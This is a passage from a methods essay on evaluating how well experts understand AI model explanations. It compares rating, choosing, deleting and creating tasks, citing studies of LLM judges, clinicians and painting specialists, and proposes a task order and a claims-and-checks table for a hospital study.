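How closely a language model's judgments match people's depends on which quality they are judging. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a language model and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action, but less well on whether it was brief enough. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which concerns explanations of a model's internal mechanisms, kappa was 0.75 and 0.86 for two measures of the final result, but 0.48 for the soundness of the plan for validating the explanation. The human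 annotators also agreed less with each other on this last measure.

Some studies compare language models with domain experts, but as judges of AI answers rather than explanations. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) measured how closely models' rankings matched those of clinical specialists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, scored −0.20. Combining several models did not help (−0.07). The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but not about the order of the others.

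*PRBench* (2025) reports much better agreement with experts than the clinical judges achieved. Two of its AI judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. These judges checked whether answers met specific criteria, while the clinical judges chose between whole answers, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, a language model can save experts time by applying a checklist, but experts still need to write it.

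For some judgements, language models may be better substitutes for experts than lay people are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support messages, two models agreed with the average of two experts' ratings at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay people.

Researchers also use language models in place of people in forward simulation tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanations, as physicians can by relying on medical knowledge.

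The hospital could use a language model to screen thousands of explanations for plain errors, such as a normal temperature described as "fever". Physicians would then judge a sample, so the researcher could check whether the model agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. But a model with access to the hospital's billing manual may rate "7Q-114" as clear, and only physicians' own judgments can show whether they understand it.

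## What a result from each task allows one to conclude

Explanations that have an advantage in one task can have none in another. In an experiment from September 2026, Rossberg and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public either to rate explanations or to choose between them. One version of each explanation used features that other people had found understandable, while the other used the most informative features. For example, to explain why a model classified someone as a smoker, the more understandable version mentioned age and weight, while the more informative version mentioned serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and GTP (a liver enzyme).

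| Result for the more understandable version | Telephone customers | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in ratings, on a scale from 10 to 50 | 1.03 points (p = 0.171) | 0.08 points (p = 0.851) |
| Probability that people chose it | 64.5% (p = 0.002) | 71.6% (p < 0.001) |

Fifty-nine people gave ratings and 60 others made choices. The percentages are estimates for a participant with an average leaning. In raw counts, participants chose the more understandable version 185 of 300 times for the telephone customers and 200 of 300 times for the medical data. A researcher who collected only ratings would have found no clear benefit from familiar features, even though the choices showed one.

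### Why the ratings and choices differed

Differences in how generously the raters scored accounted for 55.4% of the variance in the telephone ratings and 79.7% in the medical ones. But everyone rated both versions and the analysis gave each person their own baseline, so generosity alone can't have hidden a difference between the versions. Each person's scores also varied from one explanation to the next, which could still have hidden one.

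For the telephone customers, this variation may have hidden a real benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from −0.45 to 2.51 points. It poorly explains the medical result, where the interval runs from −0.80 to 0.97, making an advantage of more than one point unlikely on a scale that spans 40. Yet the preference was clearer for the medical explanations than for the telephone ones.

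A choice shows which explanation a participant finds easier to understand, but not how much easier. If every participant finds "weight" very slightly easier than "serum creatinine", they may all choose the explanation that uses "weight" even though their ratings of the two hardly differ. Seeing two explanations together can also change what people notice. In a 1999 review, Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein showed that people's preferences change systematically depending on whether they judge options together or separately. They explained this with the evaluability hypothesis, the idea that some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. For example, a reader may accept "serum creatinine" as normal medical language until they see a plainer explanation beside it.

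The two groups also answered different questions. Participants who compared explanations chose the one they understood better. Those who rated explanations used a ten-item scale, which also covered whether the explanation was interesting, whether they had learned something from it, and whether the model would make accurate predictions for all reasonable inputs. An explanation that mentions weight may be easier to understand but teach the reader less. Rossberg and colleagues adapted the scale from one for rule-based explanations, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it.

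Random assignment makes differences between the two groups of people a less likely cause, though groups of about 60 can still differ by chance.

Even the same scale can produce different results when people use it differently. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of AI answers, annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either in pairs or one at a time. The two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, and the paper suggests that annotators attended to different qualities in each format.

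Rossberg and colleagues ran their experiment with lay people. Physicians know what serum creatinine is and might well choose the explanation that mentions it.

### Clinicians' choices and their own scores

A much larger dataset shows how experts' choices relate to their own scores. *Preferred, Not Safer*, from August 2026, analyses 26,804 choices between AI answers to medical questions by more than 736 clinicians, who didn't know which model had written which answer. Clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the paper reports how often the preferred answer failed to score higher than the rejected one:

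| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Preferred answer scored no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the criteria that the clinician had scored.

The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but in most cases where the preferred answer scored no higher for accuracy, the two answers were tied. Clinicians gave both answers the same accuracy score in 36.9% of comparisons, and could reasonably choose between them on other grounds. When the scores differed, they preferred the answer they had scored as more accurate about 97% of the time.

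The stronger argument against relying on preferences is that the preferred answer can still be dangerous. The model that clinicians preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-place model. The comparison is rough because the models did not all answer the same questions.

Presentation also mattered, and preferred answers were generally longer. A statistical model based only on length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than one based only on accuracy and harmlessness (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher is better). The paper converts these figures into shares of 51.6% and 48.3%, but the two groups of qualities overlap heavily, since a model with all the features reached only 0.731. The paper also calls clarity a surface feature, whereas a researcher studying understandability wants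 to measure clarity without the distraction of length.

These clinicians judged medical answers, not explanations of a model, and could check an answer about treatment against their medical knowledge. Physicians can't use that knowledge to check whether a model really used a patient's telephone number, so their preferences between explanations are probably a worse guide to accuracy than their preferences between medical answers.

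### Experts judge 150 paintings

Ratings and choices can also be combined. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judge 150 paintings. Five specialists judged each of three categories, such as landscapes. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

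The experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all experts produce the same ranking and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once. The comparisons took 108 hours of expert time, and the ratings took seven.

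In another analysis, Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by turning the ratings into choices, treating the higher-rated painting in each pair as the winner. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the real comparisons, so the experts still agreed slightly more when comparing.

The comparisons could not show how good any painting was. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a few paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed as anchors, and converted each painting's strength in the comparisons into a score:

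score = 1 + 4 × σ(aq + b)

Here q is the painting's strength, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers choose a and b so that the anchors' scores are close to their average ratings.

A hospital could do the same with explanations. Suppose physicians agree that one explanation deserves a 2 and another a 4, and that the comparisons give them strengths of −1 and 1. Then a is about 1.10 and b is 0, so an explanation with a strength of 0.5 gets a score of about 3.5. The scores depend on the ratings of these two anchors, so if physicians overestimated how well they understood the anchors, every score will be too high.

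When experts judge paintings, their sincere opinion is close to what the study was meant to measure, because nobody needs to predict anything from a painting. Researchers who ask for opinions on explanations of a model usually want to draw a further conclusion from them.

### Three assumptions behind the usual conclusion

Suppose physicians say that they understand the list of weighted factors, and the hospital concludes that the list will help them use the model well. This conclusion rests on three premises:

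1. The response reflects understanding, not liking or agreement.
2. A physician who understands the explanation understands the model.
3. What holds in the study holds at work.

The hospital needs all three. Even if physicians really do understand the list, for example, they may ignore it on a busy ward.

### Understanding or liking?

People can be satisfied with an explanation that gives them no useful information. Shymanski compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which only sound like reasons. Participants with actionable explanations improved the most between practice and testing. But participants thought more highly of their explanations when they had performed well, whatever the quality of the explanations. Their satisfaction with the system did not depend on their performance or the type of explanation.

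Asking about each quality separately does not fully solve this problem. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a test in which people scored answers, some of which belonged to a different question. These mismatched answers deserved low scores for relevance, but people also marked them down for qualities that did not depend on the question. Similarly, a physician who dislikes the use of a telephone number may give the whole list a low score for clarity.

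Still, people tend to like explanations they can follow, so liking and understanding are often related. To check whether ratings respond to content, researchers can include a placebic explanation, such as "The model flagged this patient because her data indicate a high risk", and see whether physicians rate it lower than the list. If they rate it as highly, the ratings are not evidence of understanding. Researchers can also ask physicians to restate the explanation in their own words.

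This objection applies most to rating, because nothing in the task could reveal a mistake. Deletions are ambiguous too, though less so when physicians can tick boxes to give their reasons. In a comparison, a physician at least applies the same personal standard to both explanations.

### The explanation or the model?

A physician can fully understand a false explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules for explaining a bail model were easy to read but hid the model's use of race. Partly correct explanations can also mislead people. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, many participants felt they understood an AI whose outputs they could not predict.

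Even a faithful explanation for one patient leaves out most of the model. The list for the woman with heart failure gives three emergency admissions a weight of +16, but it doesn't show what a fourth would add or whether reduced kidney function would matter as much for a patient 40 years younger.

The premise is much safer when the explanation is itself the model, as with a short set of rules or an additive model, although people may still struggle to work out all the model's consequences. For other models, the researcher can measure faithfulness with a program, then ask physicians to predict the model's outputs for new patients. Good results on both tests make the premise reasonable for patients like those tested.

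Of the four tasks, creating explanations gives the weakest evidence about whether a model's explanation is understandable. Overlap between the expert's list and the model's explanation measures only how much reasoning they share, and the expert may never read the model's explanation.

### The study or the workplace?

The best-known evidence against the third premise comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The study tested explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food exceeded a given percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

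In a proxy task, which stands in for the real one, 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's decisions, and 62% of them preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. In the actual task, other participants saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists.

However, when the AI was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% with ingredient lists, so the lists were not the better choice. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because participants had predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation (64%).

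Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the tasks differed in more than realism, since participants in the proxy task also saw the true fat content. The participants were also crowd workers paid a few dollars to judge photographs of food, not people making decisions in their own jobs.

Later research confirms that details of the task affect the results, even in studies with experts. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) discusses two studies in which the same group of experts looked for fraudulent transactions. One found better results with explanations than without, while the other, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) warns that simplified experiments may overestimate how much explanations help.

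In other cases, explanations did help people do a realistic job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that on a manufacturing task, explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) by 7.7 percentage points for domain experts and 6.3 for non-experts. A study with only non-experts would therefore have given a roughly correct estimate of how much explanations helped experts.

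In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals look for brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. Some had the AI's help from the start, while others used it afterwards to check their work. When the AI was used as a check, adding explanations and confidence scores improved the detection of individual disturbances by a median of about 30% over an AI without them. Checking afterwards also gave more accurate counts than having help from the start, but most professionals preferred the latter, which was faster.

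These results are uncertain because the study had only eight participants. It also measured performance against the same clinical standard that the researchers had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows the AI. But it shows that experts doing their own job can prefer an arrangement that is not the most accurate. Such studies are rare. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews from 2022 and 2023 in which only about 5% of evaluations of explanations involved the intended users and a real task.

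Baer and colleagues defend simpler tests by arguing that being able to predict an AI's decisions is a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people do this under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. Simple tests are therefore useful for rejecting explanations, but they can't show that one will help at work. A rejected explanation may still help a physician spot an obvious error, such as when a heatmap highlights a chest drain, even if the physician can't predict the model's decisions in general.

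Comparing is the task most open to the objection that it doesn't resemble experts' actual work. A physician on the ward sees only one explanation while trying to make a decision about a patient. A small difference in wording that decides a comparison may have no effect there.

### What the explanation is for

"At work" can also mean several things. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with financial investments. Participants rated how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for different purposes, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the combined averages for four of the qualities, with their ranks among the 12:

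| Quality | Learning what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.24 (joint 1st) | 4.07 (4th) | 3.60 (7th) |
| Faithful | 4.10 (4th) | 4.22 (3rd) | 4.66 (1st) |
| Complete | 3.45 (11th) | 3.34 (10th) | 4.28 (3rd) |
| Consistent with what the user knows | 3.69 (9th) | 3.43 (9th) | 3.27 (9th) |

The same result can support different decisions. If physicians find a list of three factors clearer than a list of five, the hospital has a good reason to use the short list when it introduces the model to new staff. But an auditor checking whether the model relies on improper factors needs to see every factor, including the telephone number and the billing code.

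The surveys recorded opinions about imagined situations, and the crowd workers considered only an AI for personal investments. People also may not act on what they say matters. For example, participants ranked consistency with prior knowledge low for every purpose in the table, yet people in several experiments seemed to favour explanations that fitted their beliefs.

Liao and colleagues criticise researchers who ask people which explanation is "better" without stating a goal. In the hospital, the researcher could ask "Which explanation would better help you decide whether to phone this patient next week?", but this question is about usefulness rather than understandability.

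### When one physician does several tasks

Using several tasks makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, but each task can affect the next. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), a review of how people evaluate AI-written text, lists three such order effects: people get better with practice, carry impressions from one item to another, and get tired. The review recommends practice trials, short tasks, breaks, and varying the order between participants.

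Reflection can also change an opinion. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that consumers who rated a service before writing a review gave higher scores to good service and lower scores to bad service than those who wrote the review first. Physicians who have just written their own explanation may likewise give less extreme ratings.

Thinking aloud during a task can affect its result. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the actual food task, and eight preferred the explanations with similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations.

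Two recent studies ordered their tasks with these problems in mind. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explained recommendations, asked participants whether they accepted a recommendation before asking comprehension questions, which could have drawn their attention to particular details. It asked for subjective judgements last. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the painting experts gave all their ratings and then rested for two days before making comparisons, so that the comparisons could not influence the ratings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may still have remembered the paintings.

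For the hospital, a reasonable order would be:

1. Creating. The physician explains predictions before seeing any of the model's explanations.
2. Rating. The physician reads explanations for other patients, scores them and underlines any unclear words.
3. Testing. The physician predicts the model's outputs for new patients, without learning whether the predictions are right.
4. Comparing. After a break, the physician chooses between explanations for another group of patients.
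5. Deleting. The physician removes parts of explanations and gives reasons.

Physicians have to create their own explanations first because they can't forget the model's factors once they have seen them. Having them rate explanations for different patients makes it less likely that they will mark an explanation down just because it differs from their own. The ratings come before the test because a difficult test could lower physicians' confidence, and the researcher wants to know whether they overestimated their understanding beforehand.

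Comparing comes after rating for the same reason as in the painting study. It comes before deleting because a physician who has just spent five minutes looking for faults in the list may be less willing to choose it. But a plainly worded paragraph in the comparison may reveal that billing code 7Q-114 means a stay on the observation ward, and the physician would then no longer delete the code as unclear. The physician therefore has to do the underlining at first reading.

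Even in this order, writing explanations first may make physicians more thoughtful readers than they would be on the ward. The researcher could have half the panel skip the creating task and compare the two halves' ratings, but with ten physicians, each half would have only five. With a small panel, it may be better to drop the creating task or give it to other physicians. Fatigue will also affect deleting more than the earlier tasks, so the researcher should keep the session short and repeat one of the early ratings at the end to see whether physicians' standards have shifted.

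### Claims and checks

Each claim in the table applies only to the kind of expert, explanation and purpose in the study.

| Task | Claim supported | Claim not supported | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Experts find explanation A easier to understand than B | Either explanation is clear enough, or A describes the model more accurately | Ask for reasons, include "no explanation" as an option, and test predictions with A and with B |
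| Rating | Experts feel that they understand the explanation | Experts understand the explanation or can predict the model | Include a placebic explanation and a forward simulation test |
| Deleting | Experts object to particular parts, for the reasons they give | The shortened explanation is still faithful, or the model would be better without those factors | Measure the faithfulness of what remains, and test any retrained model on new patients |
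| Creating | Experts would mention these factors in these words, and the model's explanation shares some of them | The model's explanation is understandable or faithful | Measure how much experts' explanations overlap, test faithfulness with a program, and have experts read the model's explanation |
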